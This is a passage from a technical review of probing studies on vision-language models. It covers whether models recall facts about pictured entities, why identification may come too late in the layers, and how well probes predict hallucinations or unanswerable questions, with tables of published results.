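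No published study appears to apply this measure to multimodal models, although several contain parts of it. Kawasaki and colleagues cite *Inside-Out* but use the simpler gap. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) supplies an external score by comparing the likelihood of two fixed answers, one supported by the picture and one by an accompanying text. *HARMONY* (2025) combines hidden states with output probabilities, but uses them to judge the answer the model generated rather than to rank several candidates. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* comes closer, since it compares a trained readout with the model's own scores for the same multiple-choice labels.

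A multimodal version would be fairly easy to build. For a picture of a traffic light, researchers could run the model once with each candidate answer ("red", "yellow" and "green"). They would train a probe on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and compare the probe's K with the best external score for the same candidates. They would also need to repeat the test with a blank image, because a probe could rank "yellow" first for a banana without using the picture.

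## Can models recall facts about the things they see?

To answer "Who designed the building in this picture?" about a photograph of the Sydney Opera House, a model must identify the building and then recall from its training that Jørn Utzon designed it. If the question names the building, the model only has to recall the architect. A wrong answer about the picture can mean that the model didn't recognize the building, never learned who designed it, or can do each step separately but not both together.

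### Probes for the building and for the architect

An identity probe labels each photograph with the building's name, and a fact probe labels it with the architect. If every architect in the data has only one building, the two probes sort the photographs into the same groups. The fact probe could then succeed by recognizing the building, with the link from the Sydney Opera House to Jørn Utzon stored in the probe's weights rather than the model's. It would work just as well for architects who never appeared in the model's training data.

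One remedy is to train the probe on some of an architect's buildings and test it on others, though the probe might then rely on the architect's style. Another is to compare the probe's accuracy on facts the model gets right when given the building's name with its accuracy on facts the model gets wrong. If the probe does equally well on both, the facts probably come from the probe rather than the model.

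The two steps also differ in which hidden states are informative. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, trained probes to predict whether each step would succeed in four models. They counted an entity as recognized if the model said yes to its name and no to three others. Their score, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of positive cases for a probe that guesses. The table gives averages for linear probes, multiplied by 100:

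| What the probe predicts | Final image token | Last eight prompt tokens | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recognizes the entity | 86.7 | 79.4 | 74.5 |
| It answers correctly, having recognized the entity | 36.0 | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Naming the entity would fix its wrong answer | 33.2 | 52.3 | 49.8 |

The image token probably scores low in the second row because it comes before the question and so can't reflect which fact the question asks for. The third row suggests that the probes barely separate facts the model lacks from facts it has but can't retrieve. However, naming the entity fixed at most 36% of these wrong answers in any model and data set, so unless the researchers balanced the two groups, guessing should score well below 49.8 and the signal is stronger than it looks.

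### The same question with a name and with a picture

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of questions that differ only in how they refer to their subject. One might ask which country Machu Picchu is in, and the other the same about the place in the image. The images showed landmarks, food, everyday objects or handwritten digits, and the questions about digits were sums. For each of seven models, the researchers kept a question only if the model could identify the image, could answer when given both the image and the name, and could not answer from a blank or random image.

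The models answered 84.7% of the questions correctly when they received the name with an uninformative image, and 42.1% when they received only the picture.

The filter probably exaggerates this loss, because it keeps only questions that the model has already answered correctly in the named wording. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right in either form, but which ones it gets right depends on luck with the wording. After the filter, it would score close to 100% on the named form and 60% on the pictured form, although it is equally good at both. The average also includes the sums, which don't test recall of facts about an entity. Accuracy on the sums fell from 98.7% to 31.3%.

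Ashok and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the failures in a 7B LLaVA model. It read the last token at layer 20. They compared it with always predicting the more common outcome and with a cut-off on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own answer. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Questions about | More common outcome | Perplexity | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
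| Handwritten digits | 81.5 | 55.0 | 99.3 |
| Everyday objects | 64.0 | 65.0 | 98.1 |
| Food | 66.5 | 67.7 | 94.6 |
| Landmarks | 52.8 | 68.3 | 92.6 |
| OK-VQA, an existing test set | 51.3 | 60.2 | 64.3 |

The high scores may come partly from repeated questions. The researchers paired each question about objects, food or landmarks with five photographs of the same entity. If the five were split between the training and test data, the probe could have learned which questions the model tends to fail. Splitting the data by question would rule this out. The OK-VQA questions did not go through the same filters, so the model's failures on them also have more varied causes.

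Even so, the probe was useful on OK-VQA. When a probe trained on the objects, food and landmarks was used to select which questions the model should answer, the model answered 66.6% of them with an error rate of 39.2%. With the perplexity cut-off, it answered 58.0% with an error rate of 42.1%.

The researchers also turned the questions into multiple choice and applied the logit lens. When the model succeeded, the letter it eventually chose gained probability mostly between layers 15 and 25. When it failed, more of the gain came later.

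### Does the identity arrive too late?

In text-only models, the MLPs in the early layers add facts about an entity to the hidden states of its name. Attention in later layers then moves the relevant fact to the last token. Each token passes through the layers only once, so if a model doesn't identify what a picture shows until the middle layers, the layers that add facts have already run.

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation with 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia. They first asked each model to name the entity in the picture and discarded the question if the model got it wrong. Once they had 1,000 valid questions per model, they compared the model's answers with those of its original text-only backbone, which was given the entity's name. Natively multimodal models such as Gemma 3 have no separate backbone, so for them the comparison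 is presumably with the same model given the name.

Of the 14 models, 11 did worse with pictures. Gemma 3 12B and 27B showed no loss, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B did slightly better than its backbone. The researchers repeated the test with a prompt that asked the models to reason first, which for pictures included describing the image and identifying the entity. These are the accuracies for 11 of the models, in percent:

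| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE 8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Pixtral 12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral Large 124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 49 | 53 | 52 | 56 |
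| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46 | 46 | 53 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Some of the losses are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two independent scores near 30% has a standard deviation of about two points, the same size as Qwen2.5-VL 7B's loss.

GPT-4o lost only four points in Venhoff and colleagues' test, whereas Ashok and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by over 50% in every model they tested, including GPT-4o. Much of the difference is probably because Ashok and colleagues filtered for facts the model knew, and Venhoff and colleagues did not.

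Venhoff and colleagues trained identity probes at every layer of five models to find out when the identity becomes available, using 2,500 pictures from 50 ImageNet categories. Each probe's input was an average over the question's tokens. In the three LLaVA-style models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late ones. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy was high from the first layer.

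These probes can't show when the identity first appears in the decoder, because they didn't read the visual tokens. Chandhok and colleagues could identify most dog breeds from LLaVA-1.5 7B's projector output, before the decoder had processed it. The identity was evidently in the visual tokens from the start but reached the question's tokens late.

The visual information may also be in a form that the early layers can't use. LatentLens matched first-layer visual tokens mostly to word representations from a language model's middle layers, so early MLPs that learned to add facts to ordinary word vectors might not respond to these tokens.

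### What the interventions changed

Venhoff and colleagues next tried to supply the information that the early layers had not added. For each LLaVA-style model, they took 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly and the multimodal model did not. They ran the backbone on the entity's name and copied the outputs of its early MLPs into the multimodal model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions.

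The result supports the idea that these MLP outputs were missing, but it doesn't show that lateness was the reason. The outputs may already contain the fact, so copying them in could give the model the answer. The method also had an advantage over the random positions, because it chose the position where the copied outputs were expected to push the model most strongly toward the backbone's answer, which was correct for all of these questions.

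Back-patching tests more directly whether the visual tokens develop too late. It copies a model's own hidden states for the image from later layers to earlier ones, so the early layers can process them again. In the same experiment, it corrected only 13% of the answers. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) had used it on five tasks in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, closing an average of 32% of the gap between pictures and text. But on factual recall it added only 0.3 to 2.4 points, even with the best choice of layers. If slow development were the only problem, back-patching should have helped more. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the question's tokens may need more processing to identify the entity.

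The effect of written reasoning fits the late-identity explanation better. Once a model has written "Sydney Opera House", the name passes through every layer as ordinary text. Reasoning nearly closed Pixtral Large's gap and halved LLaVA-1.5 13B's. But it also raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on pictures by 11 points, although that model had no gap, so reasoning must help in other ways too.

### Earlier and later evidence

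*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately models answered questions about celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos when these were pictured and when they were named. The comparison included only entities that the model could name from the picture. Accuracy was 4.3 points lower for pictures in Qwen2-VL and 17.7 points lower in LLaVA-1.5 7B. When the question asked for a person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, as if the model had identified the person but had not gone on to recall the relative.

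They then replaced the visual tokens' hidden states partway through a run with those from a picture of a different entity. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, which has 32 layers, the model always named the new entity if they made the swap by layer 14. When they made the swap at around layer 20, it suddenly began to name the original one. By then, the relevant information from the image had apparently already passed to the later tokens.

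Cohen and colleagues also checked whether models do better with entities they can identify early. They froze the visual tokens' hidden states from one of the first five layers onward and noted which entities the model could still name. Early identification did not reduce the loss:

| Model | Identified | Accuracy with picture (%) | Accuracy with name (%) | Loss (points) | Loss as a share of accuracy with name (%) |
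|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP | Early | 26.0 | 44.2 | 18.2 | 41 |
| LLaVA-MORE with CLIP | Late | 19.2 | 34.7 | 15.4 | 45 |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP | Early | 23.4 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 44 |
| LLaVA-MORE with SigLIP | Late | 16.8 | 33.8 | 17.0 | 50 |

The models also knew more about the entities they identified early, so they had more to lose, which weakens this apparent evidence against the late-identity explanation. As a share of what they knew, the loss was only slightly smaller for those entities. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an early identity may not reach the question's tokens in time, which agrees with the probe results in *Too Late to Recall*.

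In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement about an entity and then asked about the same fact. Gemma 3 12B gave a building's true location in 2% of cases when the question named the building and in 83% when a picture showed it. The researchers propose that the model identifies a named entity early enough to detect the conflict and suppress the stored fact, but identifies a pictured one too late to do so.

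But in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, blocking the early MLPs at the image positions made the model rely less on the stored fact. Those layers must therefore have been retrieving the fact, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model identifies the pictured subject only in later layers. A simpler possible explanation is that a model can easily match a name in the question to the same name in the false statement, but has more trouble matching a picture to a name. Prompting the models to reason first made little difference.

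### Weak recognition or missing training?

Recognition is the larger problem when researchers don't filter out entities that the models fail to recognize. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied four models that reason at length before answering, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. On average, 76.3% of the models' errors came from mistaking one entity for another, and giving the name instead of the picture fixed 84.9% of those. These models can write down a name before they retrieve the fact, so their reasoning may already get around the problem of identifying an entity late in processing, leaving recognition as the main obstacle.

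Distinctive details, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter, helped the model recognize entities. Adding one to the model's reasoning before its first wrong guess raised its accuracy at naming the entity by 13.3 points, while adding a general description raised it by 2.1. The researchers then trained two Qwen3.5 models to look for such details, using only questions that asked what a picture showed. The models' accuracy on questions about facts also rose, by 2.0 and 1.6 points.

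Weak recognition may explain some, but not all, of the losses in the filtered studies. A model that names a building when asked directly might be less certain which building it is when asked about the architect. Vo and colleagues found that in 13% to 21% of all their cases, the model recognized the entity but answered the question correctly only when they named it. They tested recognition with a yes-or-no question, which is easier than producing a name, so some of these cases may still be recognition failures.

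Teaching a model to name an item is not enough to make it recall facts about that item. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) edited models to name dishes, instruments and other cultural items they had failed to recognize. The edited models could usually name the items, but they still did poorly when asked for facts about them. An edit may attach a label to a picture without connecting that label to anything else the model knows about the item.

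One possible explanation for the losses is that learning to process images made a model forget facts that its text-only backbone retains. Forgetting is probably not the main cause for LLaVA-1.5 7B, because its loss was about as large when it was compared with itself (39%, in the study by Cohen and colleagues) as when it was compared with its backbone (37%, in *Too Late to Recall*).

The other possibility is that a model has had too little training in connecting pictures with facts. Qwen2.5-VL, which showed little or no loss in recall, was trained on over four trillion tokens of multimodal data. This is compatible with the identity becoming available too late, since more training might make it available earlier. But more training might also improve recall in some other way, and five models, three of them LLaVA-style, are too few to tell.

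Ashok and colleagues suggest training the projector on factual questions about pictures as well as on captions. Researchers could also better test the late-identity explanation by training a LLaVA-style model this way on some entities, then testing it on others that it already recognizes and knows facts about. If the explanation is right, identity probes on the question's tokens should succeed at earlier layers as the gap between pictures and names narrows.

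## Can a probe tell in advance that an answer will be wrong?

Most of the probes so far were trained to detect a fact, such as the color of a traffic light or the name of a building. A probe can also be trained to predict whether the model's next answer will be correct. The label then depends on the model as well as the picture, as with the blue banana in the first section. Researchers run the model on each question, compare its answer with a reference answer and label it right or wrong. They then train the probe on what the model computes before it writes the answer.

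A system with a reliable probe of this kind could decline a question it would probably get wrong, or pass it to a stronger model, before generating an answer. Ideally, the probe would detect the model's uncertainty about a particular picture, but it might only detect kinds of question that the model often gets wrong.

### Early results from the first word

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, trained linear probes on the logits for the first word of a model's answer. The main tasks were to classify the question rather than the answer, by detecting questions that the picture could not answer, requests for harmful content, and deceptive questions, such as "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.90, 0.97 and 0.97, respectively.

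The researchers then trained similar probes on vectors from CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's vision encoder. At detecting deceptive questions, a probe on the picture alone scored 0.50 and a probe on the question alone scored 0.92. Whether a question is deceptive should depend on both the picture and the question, so the deceptive questions must have differed in wording from the ordinary ones. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the data sets were probably biased.

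A probe also predicted whether models would solve each of 1,000 math problems from the MathVista test set. It did better than the models did when asked to judge their own answers. But some of these problems are multiple choice and others require a number or a list. If a model does better on one format, a probe can improve its predictions by recognizing the format.

### HALP

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale, with eight models and 10,000 questions from six existing sets. The largest sets were AMBER (3,926 questions) and HaloQuest (2,784), and the others were POPE, MME, HallusionBench and MathVista. About two-thirds of the questions had a yes-or-no answer.

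GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference and labelled it a hallucination if it invented an object, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong. On a sample of 200, its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators 97% of the time. Only about one answer in ten was a hallucination, so even a 3% error rate in the labels could affect a sizeable share of the positive cases.

The probes were small neural networks with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. They read the average output of the vision encoder, the last visual token or the last token of the question. The table gives their AUROCs:

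| Model | Vision encoder | Last visual token, final layer | Last question token, first layer | Last question token, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| FastVLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Molmo 7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
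| Phi-4 multimodal 5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Probes worked best at the last question token in every model except FastVLM. Even a probe that scores above 0.9 raises many false alarms when errors are rare. For Molmo, the cut-off with the best balance caught 80% of hallucinations, but 46% of the answers it flagged were not hallucinations.

Two of the columns suggest that the probes relied partly on the type of question or picture. The encoder probe for Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.79 without access to the question. Some pictures are hard to answer any question about, but the probe could also have raised its score by telling MathVista diagrams from POPE photographs, which is easy to do.

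In Llama 3.2, the probe scored 0.86 at the first decoder layer, where the hidden states contain nothing about the picture because the layer comes before any cross-attention layer. The probe's best score at any depth was 0.93, so most of its success did not require the picture.

### Scoring well by recognizing the question

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about the color of a traffic light and 100 about the number of cars in a street:

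| Kind of question | Right | Wrong | Probe's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 95 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Counting | 60 | 40 | 0.40 |

The probe gives every question of one kind the same score. The 45 wrong answers and 155 right ones form 6,975 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer gets the higher score in 40 × 95 = 3,800 of these pairs. Another 2,875 are ties, and each counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 5,237.5/6,975, or 0.75, although the probe cannot predict which counting questions the model will get wrong.

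On a new set with only counting questions, the same probe would have an AUROC of 0.5. If the new set showed traffic lights in fog and never more than two cars, the error rates might be reversed, and the AUROC would then fall to 0.25.

Differences between real data sets can be much larger. *HalluScan* (2026), which studied text models, reports hallucinations in 186 of 200 answers to scientific questions and in 5 of 200 answers to commonsense questions. A detector that only recognized the domain would have an AUROC of 0.95 on the two sets combined.

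One remedy is to score each kind of question separately, as Kogilathota and colleagues did for eight domains. The average AUROC over the models was lower in every domain than the 0.87 for all questions together. It was still 0.86 for attributes such as color, so recognizing the domain cannot be the whole explanation. It was 0.69 for questions about people, landmarks and general knowledge, and 0.46 for questions about the order of events. But each domain still mixes several sources and answer formats. In the card puzzles described earlier, where every question had the same form, correctness probes scored only 0.52 to 0.61, although they had few successes to learn from.

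Recognizing hard questions also requires no knowledge of the model. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models to predict their accuracy on different kinds of visual task. The models' predictions identified the harder of two tasks 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of other models identified it 94% of the time.

Kim and Moon then trained probes on the hidden states of three models, recorded before the models solved any problems. After they removed what the other models' accuracy could explain, the remaining correlations with a model's own strengths across tasks were −0.38, −0.24 and +0.22, none clearly above zero. Each training set had only about 23 kinds of task, so the probes could easily have missed a signal.

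Some information about a model's particular weaknesses did appear once it began to answer. Kim and Moon averaged the probability that each model assigned to its own answers on five questions per task. After the same correction, this average correlated with the model's accuracy at +0.26.

For text models, *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) found that probes detected hallucinations in other models' writing almost as well as in their own model's, with AUROCs typically differing by 0.02 to 0.04. The probes evidently responded mostly to the text rather than to the writing model's internal uncertainty.

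### Do more complex probes help?

In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that small disturbances should not change a model's correct answers, while hallucinations arise where a small disturbance can change the answer. During training, they replace words and add noise to images and hidden states. They measure the disturbance as δ = 1 − cos(h, h_δ), where h is the original hidden state and h_δ is the disturbed one.

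The probe takes hidden states from three layers, together with δ, and outputs V, its estimate of the probability that the model can answer correctly. Training minimizes

L = cross-entropy at δ = 0 + λ × average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

The second term penalizes the probe when its confidence rises as the disturbance grows, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name refers to Aleksandr Lyapunov's theory of stability.

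The table compares this probe with an ordinary supervised one on four visual test sets. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Probe | POPE | TextVQA | VizWiz | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Ordinary | 98.1 | 85.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Lyapunov | 99.1 | 89.0 | 83.2 | 95.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Ordinary | 98.4 | 95.6 | 84.0 | 96.3 |
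| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Lyapunov | 99.0 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.6 |

The Lyapunov probe scored highest in all eight comparisons, by about two points on average. The scores near 99 are less impressive than they look, because the positive cases appear to be the correct answers. A probe that guesses would therefore score about as high as the model's accuracy, which Zhao and colleagues measured at 84% to 87% for LLaVA on POPE.

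The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of stability, because the new probe combines three layers through a small transformer. In tests on four text models, removing the stability penalty and limiting the probe to one layer each lowered performance by 4.2 points on average. Luan and colleagues also show that the probe's confidence falls smoothly as δ increases. But the probe receives δ as an input and is trained to produce this decline, so the result is weak evidence that the hidden states themselves are organized by stability.

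Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found little benefit from more complex probes in three text models. They gave each model correct and hallucinated answers to read, then trained probes on the last token. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached an average AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more elaborate designs did better. A small neural network differed from it by at most 0.002. In the instruction-tuned versions of the models, strengthening the penalty raised logistic regression's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, a larger gain than they got from any new architecture.

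Lee and colleagues attribute most of the signal to the difference in means between the two groups, partly because removing that direction reduced detection to chance. But removing it leaves logistic regression with almost nothing to use in any data set, as explained earlier. The linear probe did as well as the neural network, which is better evidence that a linear probe is enough here.

However, reading a supplied answer differs from predicting one the model has yet to write. In a trial with Qwen2.5-7B, the direction found with supplied answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on answers the model had generated itself. The directions for different data sets were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.12.

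### Does the probe work on a new data set?

A probe that has learned which questions in its training set are hard will usually fail on questions of another kind, so the decisive check of whether it detects a general sign of error is to test it on a new data set. Kogilathota and colleagues pooled their six data sets and split the questions at random, although they could have trained on five sets and tested on the sixth.

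The results for text models are mostly discouraging. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), both linear probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside their training set. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question-answering sets and tested them on a third, and neither its new method nor a linear probe transferred robustly. The Lyapunov probes lost 5 to 21 points when Luan and colleagues trained them on one text data set and tested them on another. The team did not report such a test for pictures.

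A probe can transfer between similar tasks. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a probe that predicted whether a model would solve a math problem worked well on both GSM8K and OlympiadBench after training on only one of them. Both sets consist of math problems, so this doesn't show that the probe would detect when a model has misread a photograph.

Vo and colleagues trained probes on vision-language models using PopVQA, then tested them on iNaturalist, which covers a different domain of entities. The probe that predicted whether the model would answer correctly scored 51.9 on their precision-recall measure. The probe that predicted whether the picture still contained enough evidence scored 84.9, but the researchers had removed that evidence by degrading the pictures, which probably leaves similar traces in any data set.

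More varied training data may help a probe work on other data sets. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied mistakes in reading text from images, using a probe on the model's attention to the picture. On data sets other than the one used for training, the probe's decisions about when to abstain were 63.6% accurate on average. Training on OCRBench v2, the most comprehensive set, raised this to 67.5%, slightly better than self-consistency, which needs no trained probe.

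A cut-off chosen where most answers are wrong will raise far too many alarms where most are right, even if the probe still ranks the answers well. This happened in *HalluScan* when the researchers applied cut-offs from other domains to commonsense questions. AUROC avoids this problem because it measures how well the probe ranks answers without using a single cut-off.

### When image, sound and text disagree

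In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on one task and used it to detect errors on another. They studied omni-modal models, which process text, images and sound together. In each training example, the picture, the sound and the sentence were about three different things, and the model had to choose which of three options described the example. Eight of the ten models followed the picture more than half the time, and no model followed the sound in more than 21% of cases.

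The researchers trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt in six open models to predict which source each model would follow. In the first 30% of the layers, accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.55, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Accuracy rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers, reaching about 0.90 in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, and declined somewhat after 80%.

They then applied the best probe to existing hallucination tests without retraining it. The risk score was the probability that the model would follow the wrong source, such as the text in a question about a picture. These are the AUROCs:

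| Test | Source the model should use | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Qwen3-Omni 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Picture | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| AVHBench, misleading video | Sound | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| AVHBench, misleading sound | Video | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| AHa-Bench | Sound | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers kept only questions whose right answer was "no". Every "yes" was therefore a hallucination, and a probe that only detected an upcoming "yes" would score 1.0. A probe from the first layer scored about 0.5, but this does not rule out that explanation, since the model has hardly begun to form its answer there. Including questions whose right answer is "yes" would show how much the probe detects beyond the coming answer. If these made up half the test and the model wrongly answered "yes" and "no" equally often, a probe that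 only detected an upcoming "yes" would score 0.5.

### Questions that the video cannot answer

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) mainly tested whether their probes transferred between data sets. The probes had to predict whether a question was answerable. A physics simulator produced 1,404 matched pairs, each with an answerable and an unanswerable version. In some unanswerable versions, a wall hides the outcome. In others, the video shows a chaotic process, such as tumbling dice, and stops before the outcome. The rest keep the original video but ask a flawed question, such as one about a ball whose color doesn't appear in the video.

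Models usually answered unanswerable questions instead of abstaining. Qwen3-VL 8B abstained on 28% of them, and on 39% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

The researchers trained logistic regression on one kind of pair and tested it on another. The table gives average AUROCs, first for all pairs and then for only those in which the model had confidently invented an answer to the unanswerable version:

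| Difference between training and test pairs | Qwen3-VL 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the video or in the question | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Hidden outcome or chaotic process | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.86 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Both | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.72 |

The best single result for Qwen3-VL is strong evidence that the probe did not rely on a visual shortcut. After training on videos with a wall, the probe separated flawed from proper questions about chaotic scenes with an AUROC of 0.91, even though both questions were about the same video, which had no added wall. The scores on invented answers also show that the probe did more than predict when the model would abstain.

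Transfer was uneven, however, with individual scores from 0.52 to 1.00. The researchers used the test labels to choose the best layer for each test. If a probe had learned nothing and its scores at Qwen3-VL's 37 layers were independent, its expected best score would be 0.54 to 0.56. A score of 0.52 or 0.57 is therefore no evidence of transfer, but the averages in the table are too high to be due to luck.

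Steering suggests that the prompt affects whether the model acts on this signal. With the prompt that allowed "I don't know", adding the "unanswerable" direction to Qwen3-VL's hidden states raised abstention on answerable questions from 11% to 54%. With the standard prompt, the same steering raised abstention only from 0% to 1%.

An answerability probe misses most ordinary mistakes. Qwen3-VL 8B answered only 54% of the answerable questions correctly, but a perfect answerability probe would have marked every answerable question as safe to answer.

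## Which test sets, benchmarks and tools are used?

Most probing studies use datasets built for other purposes. Stanford Dogs, for example, is a collection of photographs for training image classifiers. A researcher who probes a model with it still has to decide which hidden states to read, which probe to train and what to compare the score with. A few newer benchmarks of model answers, such as TRAPSBench, include probing experiments. But there appears to be no benchmark for the hidden states of multimodal language models that fixes the whole probing procedure so that scores for new models are comparable.

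### Answer benchmarks and probe benchmarks

The nearest equivalent, *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025), tests embeddings, which are single vectors that summarize a picture. It compares 50 embedding models on 130 tasks. Twenty-two of the tasks use a logistic-regression probe trained on 16 labeled pictures per class. One CLIP-style encoder averaged 86.0 on these tasks, while E5-V, which is based on LLaVA, averaged 74.5.

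Xiao and colleagues think embeddings from multimodal language models lose precision, especially for fine distinctions such as bird species. But E5-V takes its embedding from the last token after a prompt for a one-word summary, and the best word for a picture of an oriole may be "bird". The species could still be decodable from the visual tokens, which MIEB does not evaluate.

An encoder's probe score also does not reliably predict how well a vision-language model built with it will perform. In *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026), the encoder ViT-B had a higher probe score than the smaller ViT-S, but the vision-language model built with ViT-B performed worse.

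Researchers who study text-only models have more to choose from. SAE-Probes offers 113 ready-made classification tasks, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests methods for finding the parts of a model that cause its behavior. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods in one of the benchmark's two tracks.

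*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes the need for labeled data and separate classifiers for each model as an obstacle to probing multimodal models. In medicine, *Lost in the Hype* (2026) found that most probing studies covered only the layers that suited their research questions.

Studies scale hidden states differently before training a probe. *EgoArgus* (2026) scales each hidden state to length 1, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) standardizes each component, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) maps the components to a fixed range. *Cosine Misleads* warns that without standardization, a probe's accuracy may depend more on the size of the hidden states than on what can be decoded from them.

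EgoArgus is a video benchmark for AI assistants. It includes probes for four models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The probes are trained to predict each model's own probabilities for the four answer letters, not the correct answer. A good probe score therefore shows that the model's choice can be decoded at a given layer, even if that choice is wrong.

Benchmarks that score a model's answers can also include closed models, which outsiders cannot probe. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), in which models transcribe a picture of a grid, tests GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. It has probe results only for InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL because the other two do not have open weights.

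### Generated scenes

CLEVR's computer-generated scenes suit tests of color, shape, size, material and number, because the program that draws a scene also records exactly what is in it. PaintSkills offers similar control for tests of counting and position. Chandhok and colleagues chose it partly because its objects are placed uniformly, so a model can't do well by relying on the fact that people are more often on chairs than under them.

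A probe trained on exact labels can still use shortcuts. CLEVR has about ten questions per scene, so a random split by question can put the same scene in both the training and the test set. The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. For example, the number of small green metal cylinders to the left of a cube is probably low.

Generated scenes look alike, so researchers should check that a result holds on other material. For example, *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) trained and tested probes for the beliefs of characters in videos, first on generated grid worlds and then on MMToM-QA, a more realistic dataset.

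### Photographs

Stanford Dogs and CUB, a collection of bird photographs, test whether a model can distinguish similar categories. They help show where a model loses detail, since it can often recognize a dog without identifying the breed. But both sets date from 2011, so their pictures may be in a model's training data.

The full sets have 120 breeds and 200 species. Chandhok and colleagues report a chance level of 6.6% for both, which corresponds to about 15 choices. Scores are therefore comparable only between studies that use the same classes.

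The text-only baseline also points to a possible flaw in the breed test. Vicuna, which was not given the pictures, chose the right breed 11.6% of the time. Unless this was luck, some breeds or some positions in the list of choices must have been correct more often than others. On CUB, Vicuna scored 7.7%, much closer to chance.

The background of a photograph can also help a probe. Chandhok and colleagues edited photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and probed LLaVA-NeXT's vision encoder:

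| Version of the photograph | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
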